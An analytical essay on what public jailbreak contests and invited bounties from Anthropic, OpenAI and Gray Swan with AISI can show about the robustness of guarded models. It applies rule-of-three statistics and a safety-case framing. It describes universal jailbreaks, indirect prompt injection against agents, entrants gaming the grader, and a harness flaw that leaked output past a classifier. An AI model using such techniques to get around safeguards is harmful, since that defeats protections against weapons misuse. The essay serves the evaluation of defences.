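# What public jailbreak challenges can and cannot show about deployed robustness

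## What is a public jailbreak challenge, and what have the main ones found?

A public jailbreak challenge is a time-limited contest, open to anyone, to break an AI model's safeguards, usually for a prize. A jailbreak is an input or strategy that makes the model give help its safeguards should block, such as instructions for producing a nerve agent. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have run such contests or similar ones since 2024, most of them about chemical and biological weapons. A challenge holds if no entry meets the standard set in its rules, and falls if at least one does.

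Developers cite tests by outsiders when they release a product. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released that September, describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor. It cites offline tests and a programme of "internal and external jailbreak testing". How well such evidence supports a claim about a product depends on who attacked what, for how long, and under which rules.

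### Guarded models and universal jailbreaks

Language models are trained to refuse certain requests, but attackers regularly find ways round that training. Some developers therefore add classifiers, which are separate models that sort text into permitted and forbidden. A guarded model is a language model with classifiers screening its inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's design, which uses two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and cuts it off if the estimated harm passes a threshold.

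Sharma and colleagues tested what each layer contributes by running a random tenth of attackers' prompts from an earlier bounty against several versions of the system. A model with no safety training gave harmful detail in response to about 16% of them, and the ordinary, safety-trained model to about 14%. With the input classifier the rate fell to 2%, and with both classifiers to 0.5%. The starting rate is low, probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of the forbidden questions to get them past the safeguards. Still, nearly all of the protection on these prompts came from the classifiers.

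Newer systems have more layers of defense. OpenAI protects GPT-5.6, its mid-2026 model, with refusal training and with classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while a further check runs. A fast classifier also scans every conversation for sensitive topics and passes what it flags to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether to block the response. For Astra, OpenAI also lists offline detection, which looks for abuse after the event. A contest result that says only that the model resisted attack is therefore incomplete, because readers also need to know which of these layers were in place.

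Most of the contests ask for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that works on the great majority of forbidden requests in a field. Sharma and colleagues base this focus on what a non-expert would need from a chatbot to build a weapon. The person needs reliable answers because they cannot check scientific claims, help with nearly all of the many stages of the work, and specific, correct detail. A universal jailbreak meets all three conditions and in effect turns the guarded model into an unguarded one, while a single leaked answer meets at most the third.

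The same paper quantifies the difference with a rough model. Suppose that at each step of a process, the attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer and a 40% chance of a partial one, which is roughly how the best single attacker did in Anthropic's bounty. If partial answers were worthless, the attacker would need a detailed answer at every step. The chance of that would be about 0.6% for ten steps (0.6 to the tenth power) and about 0.004% for twenty. With a universal jailbreak, the probabilities don't multiply this way, because whatever works at one step works at the next.

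Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative, and it rests on some generous assumptions. Partial answers are surely worth something, the steps are unlikely to be independent or equally hard, and an attacker who fails at a step can try it again. OpenAI nevertheless reasons in much the same way. In its threat analysis for GPT-5.6, it expects a biological attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, and expects useful help with a cyberattack to take dozens to hundreds of turns, so the effort required would rise steeply for an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each turn.

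Both arguments apply best to novices. A trained scientist who lacks one piece of a procedure may gain a lot from a single answer, and OpenAI's analysis includes help to experts as a separate concern. A contest for universal jailbreaks therefore tests a defence against one kind of threat actor. Threat actors are the attackers a safeguard is meant to stop, described by their skill, money and time.

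### Open challenges, invited bounties and contracted red teams

Outside attacks on a model, often all called "red teaming", are arranged in different ways that affect what a result means. Anyone may enter an open challenge. Anthropic's demo of February 2025 was one, and its results appear in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's public announcement of the work. Another was the contest that Gray Swan, a company that runs an online arena for attacking AI systems, held in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes this contest as the largest public red-teaming competition up to that time.

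A bug bounty is a standing or invited programme that pays for reported breaks, often under a confidentiality agreement. Developers have mostly used invited programmes for jailbreaks in dangerous fields. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems that March, but excluded jailbreaks and directed interested researchers to private campaigns on particular harms. One of those campaigns, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), began a month later. It admitted vetted specialists in attacking models on biology, along with successful applicants, and required all of them to keep their prompts, the model's answers and their findings secret. In July OpenAI (2026) turned it into an ongoing private programme, which still requires an application and a non-disclosure agreement.

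A contracted red team is a smaller group of specialists whom the developer engages directly. Anthropic says that Haize Labs, Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked other prototypes of its classifiers. Such teams can report how much work a jailbreak took as well as whether they found one. For certain kinds of malicious request, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. AISI also reports finding vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

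These distinctions matter for reading the published figures, because many come from invited bounties even when later accounts suggest that anyone could take part. The "thousands of hours of red teaming" in the subtitle of Sharma and colleagues' paper were done by people Anthropic had selected from a pool of applicants. Selection may well have raised their average skill. It also means that we can't tell from the figure what people who weren't invited would have done.

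### The record so far

The table sets out the main programmes.

| Programme | Dates | Entrants | Hours of attack | Prize | Target questions | Defence fixed during the contest? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues: Anthropic's prototype bounty (invited) | Two months in 2024 | 800 applied, 405 invited, 183 active | 4,720 (mean estimate; 90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | Up to $15,000 a report; $95,000 paid in all | 10 | No updates reported | Held: no universal jailbreak |
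| Anthropic: demo (open) | 3–10 February 2025 | 339 counted, out of 13,960 | About 3,700 for the 339 | $10,000 and $20,000 offered; $55,000 paid in all | 8 | Yes | Fell: four passed, one with a jailbreak judged universal |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*: Gray Swan and AISI agent challenge (open) | 8 March–6 April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | Not given; 1.8 million attempts | $171,800 pool | 44 scenarios, on 22 models | No updates reported | Fell: over 62,000 successful attacks |
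| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 biology bounty (invited) | 28 April–27 July 2026 | Not given | Not given | $25,000, later raised to $50,000 | 5 | Not stated | None announced |
| OpenAI: ongoing biology bounty, GPT-5.6 onward (invited) | From July 2026 | Not given | Not given | $50,000 | Not given | Not stated | None announced |

In the prototype bounty, which Anthropic ran through the bounty company HackerOne, entrants received a description of how the defence worked and ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded their results by rubric. According to Sharma and colleagues, an unguarded model first answered each question, and its answers provided a list of expected details. The grader counted how many of those details appeared in the entrant's answer and compared the count with the unguarded model's average. An answer qualified for payment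 if it reached half of that average, and the payment rose with the number of questions answered. For most of the programme, an entrant could submit once, learn which answers had qualified, and try once more.

None of the 113 submitted reports reached the halfway mark on all ten questions, and nine reached it on more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gives, the best single report answered five questions, and the best entrant answered six across all their reports. Winning required success on all ten questions, but a universal jailbreak is defined as one that works on the great majority of requests, so a strategy that worked on nine would have met the definition and still failed to win. The stricter results matter because five or six out of ten is well short of both the definition and the winning requirement.

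If anything, the scores overstate the partial successes. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful entrants had largely exploited the grading, either by rewording questions until they looked harmless or by drawing out very long answers that picked up rubric points through length. Many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's.

The prototype, however, refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a product. By February 2025 Anthropic had reworked the method so that refusals on ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and it then opened a public demo with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of the four strategies universal. It judged another borderline because the participant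 had fed the model parts of the answer to the last question and had changed the approach considerably for some others. The remaining two did not meet the contest's criteria for universality. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes those two participants as using several separate jailbreaks.

Anthropic's prototype bounty tested a strict defence, which held, and its demo tested a practical one, which fell. The two results are hard to compare because nearly everything else changed as well, including the field of the questions, their number, the participants, the prize and the feedback on offer. Even the hours were counted differently. In the bounty, an "active" participant was someone who had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked at least three times. In the demo, Anthropic counted only people who had passed at least one question. That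 rule leaves 339 people and some 3,700 hours, or about 11 hours each, against about 26 hours for each active participant in the bounty. Counting everyone who tried the demo gives 13,960 people and more than 10,000 hours. Anthropic says it used the narrower count to focus on people with some ability, but that count also leaves out most of the time that people spent failing.

The Gray Swan contest tested agents, which are language models with access to tools such as email, files or payment systems. An attack succeeded if it made an agent break one of its operator's policies, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. Some entrants attacked directly through the chat window, while others planted instructions in material that the agent would read, a method known as indirect prompt injection. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.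 Every model failed repeatedly, and entrants achieved every target behaviour. The contest is good evidence about agents in 2025, but it provides little evidence about whether classifiers can keep weapons knowledge from a chatbot's users, because it was not designed to test that kind of defence.

Its headline success rate also depends on the denominator. Dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%, while *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports 12.7% per user session, and a person may make many attempts in one session. Both figures are correct, but either one given without its unit could easily mislead a reader about how hard the agents were to break.

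The public knows little about OpenAI's biology bounties beyond their terms. The first, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), invited attacks on ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with a set of ten questions. That September, *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the ten questions and offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer all of them, or $10,000 for doing so with several prompts. The GPT-5.5 version of 2026 cut the questions to five, which made the task easier, but its other rules were strict. Entrants had to use one prompt in a fresh conversation, without setting off the moderation system, and only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. OpenAI's announcements don't give the number of entrants or the hours spent, and it does not appear to have published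 an outcome. OpenAI may have learned a great deal from these programmes, but outsiders can cite them only as evidence that testing took place.

### Three claims that people rest on a result

Suppose that a challenge holds. One may then want to assert any of the following.

The failure claim: these entrants, in the time they had, did not break this system.

The cost claim: breaking this system takes a large amount of skilled effort.

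The safety claim: the deployed product is safe against misuse.

In practice the three run together easily, since each sounds like a slightly bolder wording of the one before. They are in fact quite different, and the difference shows once the premises are written out. The failure claim already needs two:

1. The graders recognised a success when they saw one.
2. Entrants submitted the breaks they found.

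The premise that submissions were graded accurately seems to hold for the February demo. Anthropic reviewed the automated grader's records and found that it had declined to grade about 1% of submissions, and that 0.26% of all submissions would have been graded differently on a second run. The company also regraded by hand the submissions of the two people who had stopped one question short. The premise that people report the breaks they find is harder to check, because someone who keeps a break secret leaves no record of it.

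To reach the cost claim one must add at least the following:

3. The entrants were competent and made a serious effort.
4. Their hours went into different lines of attack, and not into the same few ideas over and over.
5. A later attacker cannot simply copy a break that someone else has found.

A contest measures how much effort it takes to discover a jailbreak. Once a jailbreak circulates, other people may be able to use it with almost no effort, even if it was hard to find.

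The safety claim takes all of this for granted and needs more:

6. The system in the contest is the system on sale, with the same classifiers, thresholds and surrounding software.
7. The target questions stand for what an attacker would need to know.
8. The attackers who matter have no more skill, money or time than the entrants had.
9. The first eight premises remain true while the product is in use.

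Anyone who seriously makes the safety claim needs an argument for each of these, which the contest itself doesn't provide. Providing those arguments is roughly the purpose of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level in its intended use.

Anthropic's prototype bounty provides strong support for the failure claim but none for the safety claim, because premise 6 is false. The prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a deployed product. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this. They tested an improved version, with far fewer refusals, on recorded attacks, and they warn that the results may not be fully representative because no human attacker had targeted that version.

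The claim that the bounty held also depends on counting only the classifiers as the "system". One report at first appeared to be a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a flaw in the software around the classifiers that let up to 128 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the answer as harmful. Sharma and colleagues attribute the success to this flaw and do not count it against the classifiers, though they conclude that red teams should attack the deployment software as well. Their decision is fair if the question is whether the classifiers work, but the report looks very much like a break if the question is whether a guarded model can be broken as delivered to its users.

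One confirmed universal jailbreak proves that a system can be broken under the contest's conditions, almost regardless of who the other entrants were or how hard they tried. One could still reasonably describe the system as hard to break if, like the February demo, it was broken only on the sixth day, after thousands of hours of attempts. Nor does a successful jailbreak establish that the product is dangerous, which depends on further premises. Anthropic points out, for example, that its demo gave attackers a grader that told them at once whether an answer was good enough, which no real weapon-maker would have. The company concluded from the demo only that the classifiers can help reduce the risk, especially in combination with other methods.

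### An older objection from cryptography

Doubts of this kind are much older than language models. In the 1990s, companies that sold encryption products often offered a prize to anyone who could break them, and advertised it when nobody did. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier criticized this practice in "The Fallacy of Cracking Contests" (Schneier, 1998), an essay in his security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. He gave three reasons why a product that has survived a contest is not obviously more trustworthy than one that never had a contest.

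Schneier's first complaint is about the rules. Professional codebreakers assume that the attacker knows everything about a cipher except the key, and they count any weakness as a result. Contests typically withhold the design and fix in advance what counts as a win. His example is FEAL, a weak cipher that survived a contest. Its designers published an encrypted file in the mid-1980s and offered a prize for decrypting it. Nobody won, but cryptographers meanwhile broke the cipher repeatedly by other methods, and everyone came to agree that it was badly flawed.

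Schneier next objects that nobody controls the analysis. If ten people each spend 100 hours on a contest, the sponsor does not know whether that makes 1,000 hours of analysis or whether they all tried the same things, and may not even know whether they were competent. Finally, he thinks prizes are a poor incentive. At $125 an hour, a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks of a competent analyst's time, which he considers too little even to read through the code, and the analyst may get nothing.

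Schneier illustrates the argument with his own house. He could offer $10,000 to the first person to break in and steal a book. If no one steals the book, perhaps no burglar heard of the offer, or perhaps one got in, looked around, and decided to come back when there was something more valuable to steal.

Schneier does allow for exceptions in the essay. He thought well of the company RSA's challenges to factor large numbers, because researchers already cared about the problem. He also defended his own contest for the cipher Twofish, which paid for the best criticism of a fully published design and did not specify what a winning criticism had to be. He therefore objects to using contests to measure security, but accepts that they can produce useful information.

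Some of Schneier's criticisms have less force against the jailbreak challenges. Anthropic told its bounty hunters how the defence was built, paid them for partial success, and published an estimate of their hours with an error range, which is better than what Schneier had in mind. His complaint about rules applies with little change, because a fixed list of five, eight or ten questions defines in advance what counts as winning. An entrant who found some other way to get dangerous help from the model could not have submitted it.

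Schneier recommends judging a system's trustworthiness by how much analysis it has received, rather than by contests, but this is harder to apply to guarded models. He had in mind ciphers whose designs stayed the same while experts studied them for years or decades, and guarded models change sooner than that. OpenAI's bounty on GPT-5.5 closed after three months, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope, with its own classifiers and refusal training. What attackers learned about GPT-5.5 is evidence about GPT-5.6 only to the extent that the two systems share weaknesses. Developers can therefore cite at most months of analysis, and they report it as total hours, both for the prototype bounty and for Anthropic's later bounty campaigns on four classifier systems. Schneier's question about the ten people with 100 hours each applies to each of those totals.

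## How much do hours without a break prove?

Schneier doubted that ten people who each spend 100 hours on a contest have done 1,000 hours of analysis between them. Engineers who test machinery do add up hours this way. NIST's *What models and assumptions are typically made when Bayesian methods are used*, part of a reliability handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats ten tools running for 100 hours each as equivalent to one tool running for 1,000. If attackers were like tools in this respect, a total of hours without a break would put a definite limit on how easily people can break a system. But even then, the limit would be looser than the totals suggest. The calculations below use counts and hours that Anthropic published, but the calculations are not Anthropic's.

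### The rule of three

Suppose that entrants find qualifying breaks, meaning jailbreaks that count under a contest's rules, at an average discovery rate of λ per hour of attack. Suppose also that this rate is the same for every attacker and stays constant, so that an attacker's first hour is as likely to produce a break as the thirtieth. The system's exposure is the total hours of attack, T. The chance of seeing no break is then e^(−λT), which shrinks as either the discovery rate or the exposure grows.

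We can find the highest break rate that is still plausible after a contest with no breaks by setting the chance of that result to 5%. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = 2.996, so λ is about 3/T. At any higher rate, the contest would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one break. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Anthropic's prototype bounty had no qualifying break in an estimated 4,720 hours. By the rule of three, the highest rate compatible with that result is one break per 1,570 hours. At that rate, one person working full time would find a universal jailbreak roughly every nine months, and a contest twice as long would produce six on average. The bounty result cannot distinguish a defence with that break rate from one that nobody would ever break.

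Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects that nobody in a trial has suffered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that drug regulators require the rule of three in such cases, but warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is. Similarly, the prototype's limit of one break per 1,570 hours looks worse than the February demo's average of one per 3,700, although only the demo was broken. This comparison is misleading because it sets one system's worst plausible rate against another's average. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any report of zero events how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. A contest's total hours measure only exposure, and whether anyone would have noticed a break depends on the grading.

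*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what it costs to jailbreak various models, and it reports a failure to find a universal jailbreak as a lower bound. In those cases it puts a "greater than" sign before the cost, so readers can see that the figure is where testing stopped.

The prototype's limit also depends on Anthropic's decision not to count the report that exploited a flaw in the surrounding software. Had Anthropic counted it, the bounty would have had one break in 4,720 hours instead of none. For one failure, NIST replaces the factor of 3.00 with 4.74, which would change the limit from one break per 1,570 hours to one per 1,000.

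### "Held" and "fell" as evidence about the rate

The demo drew about 3,700 hours of attacks, and Anthropic judged one of the resulting jailbreaks universal. The natural estimate is one break per 3,700 hours, but a rate estimated from a single event is very imprecise. NIST's factors for turning such an estimate into a 95% range are 0.1795 and 39.4978 for one failure, so the demo's result is consistent with anything from one break per 660 hours to one per 146,000. That range includes both a system that a small team could break every month and one that would survive dozens of contests of the same size.

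The prototype tested in the bounty and the demo system together received 8,420 hours of attack and suffered one universal jailbreak, which was in the demo. If both systems had the same discovery rate, a single jailbreak would still occur in the demo 44% of the time, because the demo received 3,700 of those hours. The results are therefore weak evidence that people can break one system more often than the other.

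The result depends on what counts as a break. If we include the jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline, the demo had two breaks and the bounty had none, a split that equal break rates would produce 19% of the time. If we count all four people who passed every question, the figure drops to 4%, which would be fairly good evidence that the demo system was easier to break. But two of those four used several separate jailbreaks, which would not have won the bounty either, so the fair comparison counts only one or two breaks. With that count, the contests don't show that one system was easier to break than the other.

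There is still good reason to think the systems differed. The prototype refused far more ordinary traffic, and a filter that blocks more traffic overall will presumably block more attacks. But someone who knew this about how Anthropic built the systems would rank the prototype as the harder target without looking at either result.

### Where the model fits badly

The demo is evidence against a constant rate, because all four full passes came in the last two of its seven days. If people had attacked evenly throughout the week at a constant rate of success, the chance of that would be under 1% (two-sevenths to the fourth power). The prizes may be part of the explanation, since Anthropic announced them only on the third day. But people also learn as they go, and it takes time to develop a strategy that gets the model to answer eight questions.

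Later bounties give similar evidence. In one, Anthropic reports, four jailbreaks each got the system to answer every target question, and the attackers said finding them took an average of 27 hours. Against another system, the only such jailbreak took 100 hours. The 339 people in the demo's narrower count spent an average of about 11 hours each. If most breaks come after the twentieth or thirtieth hour, 3,700 hours of short attempts are a weak test of what one persistent person could do, and the rule of three gives too low an upper limit on that person's rate of success.

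Some hours of attack also test a system harder than others. The *AI Security Leaderboard* reports that search guided by experts found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two models that proved easy to break. In Anthropic's bounty on one of its later systems, no jailbreak produced answers to all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But according to a footnote in Anthropic's paper, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

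The rule of three therefore limits only how many breaks to expect from more hours of the same kind, by people with the same mix of skills. Applying that limit to a different group of attackers requires an argument that the two groups are alike.

### How Anthropic estimates the hours

Even the 4,720 hours are an estimate. Anthropic's logs showed when each attacker sent a query, but not how long they spent thinking or writing prompts in another window. The company therefore divided time into blocks of equal length, counted an attacker as working throughout any block in which they sent at least one query, and added up the time in those blocks.

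The estimate of hours worked depends heavily on the block length. Someone who sends only two queries, at 10:02 and 10:40, is counted as working for ten minutes with five-minute blocks and for an hour with half-hour blocks. To choose the length, Anthropic asked 69 participants during the programme how many hours they had worked. It paid them $50 each and told them that the payment did not depend on their answer. It then picked the block length that brought the hours estimated from the logs closest to the hours reported in the survey.

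To measure the uncertainty, Anthropic redrew the survey sample at random 100,000 times and recalculated the total each time. It also tested the resulting ranges by repeatedly fitting the method to 45 respondents and checking it against the other 24. A range had to run from about the 0.05th to the 99.95th percentile of the recalculated totals to contain the true survey total in 90% of these checks. An ordinary 90% range would have been much too narrow, so the block method's errors are larger than sampling error alone would explain. After this correction, the 90% interval for the bounty is 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

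By the rule of three, the low figure gives a limit of one break per 1,080 hours and the high figure one per 2,470, which is about nine and four breaks respectively in 10,000 hours. However, the correction cannot remove an error that all the respondents share, and Anthropic acknowledges that people may overstate their hours, which would make a defence look stronger. The company's summary claim of "over 3,000" hours is sensibly cautious because it is just below the bottom of the interval.

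Anthropic checked whether automated attacks, which can run all night, had distorted the total. Leaving out queries sent much faster than any person had managed by hand changed the estimate by less than 150 hours. For a bounty on a later system, Anthropic used five-minute blocks and estimated 1,736 hours. Such short blocks probably miss more of the work people do between queries, so that figure may not be quite comparable with the 4,720 hours.

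### Whose attempts count

The choice of which people to include can matter as much as the estimate of their time. The demo's single universal jailbreak supports quite different conclusions under Anthropic's narrow count of participants and its wide one:

| | 339 people who passed a question | All 13,960 people |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | About 3,700 | More than 10,000 |
| Chats | More than 300,000 | More than 800,000 |
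| Average hours per universal jailbreak | 3,700 | 10,000 |
| 95% range, in hours per universal jailbreak | 660 to 146,000 | 1,800 to 395,000 |
| Chance that a single break lands in the demo, if the prototype had the same rate | 44% | 68% |

The wider count makes the demo system look nearly three times as robust. Anthropic published both counts but put the less flattering one in its headline, so there is no sign of a self-serving choice. The extra 13,600 people stayed for less than half an hour each on average, and most were surely just curious. Leaving them out seems right for measuring what a determined attacker can achieve.

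Still, the narrow count includes only people who succeeded, so it leaves out anyone who attacked for twenty hours without passing a question. The prototype bounty avoided this problem by using attempts and refusals to decide who counted as an active participant. If Anthropic had used the same test for the demo, the total would probably have been between the two figures, and readers could have compared the two contests more fairly.

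### Four systems compared

In January 2026 Anthropic published the most useful numbers so far, from bounties on four successive systems. The first used separate input and output classifiers, much like the earlier design. The second replaced them with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the question and so catches answers that look innocent on their own. The third was a two-stage cascade in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. The fourth, the production-grade system, uses a linear probe, a very simple detector that reads the guarded model's internal activity, as its low-compute first stage.

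The paper's main measure is the high-risk vulnerability discovery rate, which is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found divided by the number of queries attackers sent. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that answers at least six of the eight target questions, each with at least half the rubric score of an unguarded model. Anthropic chose a rate because the four systems received very different amounts of attack, and a raw count or the time to the first break depends strongly on how many people were trying. Requiring six answers rather than all eight also helps, because it gives Anthropic more attacks to count.

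The last two columns of the table below are not Anthropic's. The final column gives the one-sided p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the newer system if it were no better than the system with two classifiers.

| System | High-risk breaks | Queries | Breaks per million queries | 95% range | p against the two-classifier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 | |
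| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32 | 0.25 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 21 | 0.11 |
| Production grade | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 | 0.15 |

The observed discovery rate was almost three-quarters lower for the production-grade system than for the two-classifier system, and Anthropic describes the production-grade system's results as the strongest of the four. The two systems had fourteen high-risk breaks between them, and the production-grade system received 22% of their combined queries. If the two systems were equally robust, each break would have a 22% chance of occurring in the production-grade system, so it would be expected to have about three of the fourteen, but it had one. Chance alone would give it one or none about 15% of the time, which is the p-value of 0.15.

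That is suggestive evidence that the newer system is harder to break, but it falls well short of proof. The 95% range for the comparison runs from attackers breaking the newer system nearly twice as often as its predecessor to breaking it less than a hundredth as often.

The absence of any universal jailbreak in the production-grade bounty is weaker evidence still. Four jailbreaks answered all eight questions at the half-detail mark against the two-classifier system, and none did against the production-grade system. If the two systems had equal rates of such jailbreaks, that would happen 37% of the time. Because this bounty lasted only 1,736 hours, the rule of three puts the upper limit at one universal jailbreak per 580 hours, a much weaker guarantee than the old prototype's. Anthropic also points out that the system had the longest minimum discovery time of the four, at 30 hours. But this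 measure favors a system with only one break, because the quickest of thirteen discoveries will nearly always be quicker than a typical one.

Pooling the three newer systems gives better evidence of progress. All three judge answers in context, and together they had eight high-risk breaks in 993,000 queries, against thirteen in 695,000 for the system that does not (p is about 0.045). Nobody planned this comparison in advance, so it only tentatively suggests that the change of design helped, and the data cannot show that each later version improved on the one before.

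The bounties also changed between systems. From the two-stage cascade onward, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and showed attackers the old ones with their rubrics. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and less for partial ones, and stopped charging queries against a limited credit. The net effect of these changes on breaks per query is unknown. Some, such as the sample rubrics, should have raised the rate. Others probably lowered it, because attackers with unlimited free queries can waste them, and an attacker whose attack answers six of the eight questions has less reason to submit it.

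Anthropic counted queries only from people who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers, to exclude those who had joined for free access to the model. This is reasonable, but it would also exclude a careful attacker who rarely triggered a refusal. A stricter classifier also refuses more queries, which puts more people above 5% and raises the total. Two systems could therefore have different discovery rates even with the same attackers and the same breaks.

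None of this undermines the paper's engineering result. The production-grade system adds 3.5% as much computing overhead as the two-classifier system, and it refuses 0.05% of production traffic instead of 0.073%. A developer would prefer it even if the two were equally hard to break.

### What more exposure would add

If a contest finds no universal jailbreak, doubling its hours only halves the upper limit on the jailbreak rate. To support a claim of at most one universal jailbreak per 10,000 hours, a system would need 30,000 hours without one, more than six times the hours in the prototype bounty. At 26 hours each, that takes about 1,150 active participants. Good systems can also fail a test that allows no breaks. A defence twice as robust as the claim requires, with one break per 20,000 hours, would still have a 78% chance of at least one break in 30,000 hours. For this reason, NIST recommends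 allowing some failures, which requires a longer test. With one break allowed, the same claim needs 47,400 hours.

Comparing two systems takes even more data. Reliably showing that one has half the discovery rate of the other takes roughly 55 breaks in total. At rates like those in Anthropic's bounties, that would mean about two million queries on each system. Less additional data would have strengthened the evidence for the large drop that Anthropic observed. If the company had doubled the production-grade bounty to 396,000 queries and seen one more high-risk break, the p-value would have fallen from 0.15 to about 0.05.

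Developers could also state in advance when a contest ends, which takes no extra effort. The demo ran for a fixed week, and the range of 660 to 146,000 hours per break assumes a fixed length. If Anthropic had instead planned to stop at the first universal jailbreak, and it had come after 3,700 hours, the low end of the range would be 1,000 hours per break. The same result would then be stronger evidence of robustness. A prize can make a fixed-length contest more like one that stops at the first break. Anthropic offered $20,000 only to the first person with a universal jailbreak, so anyone close behind had less reason to finish once the prize was won, and the count of one may be too low.

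The starting point must also be set in advance. A system that attackers break once per 1,000 hours on average has only a 5% chance of surviving its first 3,000 hours, as the rule of three implies. But if the developer can restart the count after each break, the system has about an 80% chance of going 3,000 hours without a break at some point in a 30,000-hour programme.

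## Do entrants and prizes match the attackers that matter?

An hour of attack is useful evidence about a threat actor only if the entrant is about as skilled, well equipped and determined as that actor. Organisers control this only in part, because they set the prize and the conditions of entry, but people decide whether to take part and how hard to try.

Whether the entrants are good enough also depends on whom the safeguard should stop. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) define the attacker for a hypothetical developer as a novice, one person with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. They accept a red team as a stand-in for these novices if its members are more competent on average, have competitive resources, and have good reason to try.

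### Who takes part

For its prototype bounty, Anthropic asked applicants about their experience and gave them open-ended questions. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, scored the answers from one to five for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited the highest scorers. Most of them had attacked language models before, and some hunted bugs full time. The typical participant was very probably better at jailbreaking than the typical person who wants a weapon. That the prototype withstood their attacks is therefore somewhat reassuring about novices.

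Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone who lacks experience in the field of harm, such as biology, but not necessarily in jailbreaking. A programmer who could not culture a bacterium may be very good at getting round classifiers. Comparing averages also leaves out the best attackers, who are the most likely to break a defence. Clymer and colleagues partly allow for this. In their method, the developer records how many forbidden requests each red team member gets answered over time and combines the records into a distribution, so a rare, very able attacker adds only a little risk. That works as long as attackers keep their methods to themselves. If one of them publishes a universal jailbreak, every novice can use it, so Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep searching the internet for jailbreaks after launch.

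Self-selection can also make the entrants weaker than the attackers. The people best able to break a guarded model may have better-paid work, or may belong to an organisation that has no interest in contests. Some will not want to identify themselves, and OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience. Anthropic scored applicants on ethics, so it presumably turned away some of those who most resembled the people its classifiers should stop. That would be harmless if ethics and skill were unrelated, but the bounty's results can't show whether they are.

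A system can survive a contest because nobody able to win it entered, and this is more likely when the pool of entrants is small. Suppose that one potential attacker in 500 can find a universal jailbreak of a certain system. A random pool of 183 such attackers, the number of active participants in the prototype bounty, would contain nobody with this ability 69% of the time ((499/500) to the power of 183). A pool of 339, the demo's narrower count, would contain nobody with it 51% of the time.

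Entrants are not a random sample. If able people are twice as likely as others to enter, so that one entrant in 250 has the ability, the chance that none of 183 entrants has it falls to 48%. If they are half as likely, it rises to 83%. At the original rate of one in 500, an organiser would need about 1,500 entrants for a 95% chance of attracting at least one able person, and that person might still give up before finding anything.

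Many more people may try to break a product after launch than during a challenge. If 100,000 people try and one in 500 is able to, 200 people can break it. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues expect safeguards to become less effective after deployment. They add that the people who find and share jailbreaks may not intend harm themselves.

The prototype bounty does set an upper limit on how common the ability is. None of the 183 participants succeeded, so by the rule of three, the share of people with the ability could still be as high as one in 60, assuming that an able participant would have succeeded in the time available. That share would be alarming in a product that many people attack.

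### The experts outside the bounty

The clearest evidence that a bounty can miss capable attackers is Anthropic's footnote about its two-stage classifier system. The bounty's entrants spent an average of 33 hours on each high-risk vulnerability and found no full universal jailbreak, but outside experts using automated tools and substantial effort did.

Contests usually differ in their defences as well as their attackers, which makes their results hard to compare. Here the system was the same, so a weaker defence can't explain why the experts succeeded. A developer who had seen only the bounty would have overestimated how well the system resists a skilled and well-equipped team.

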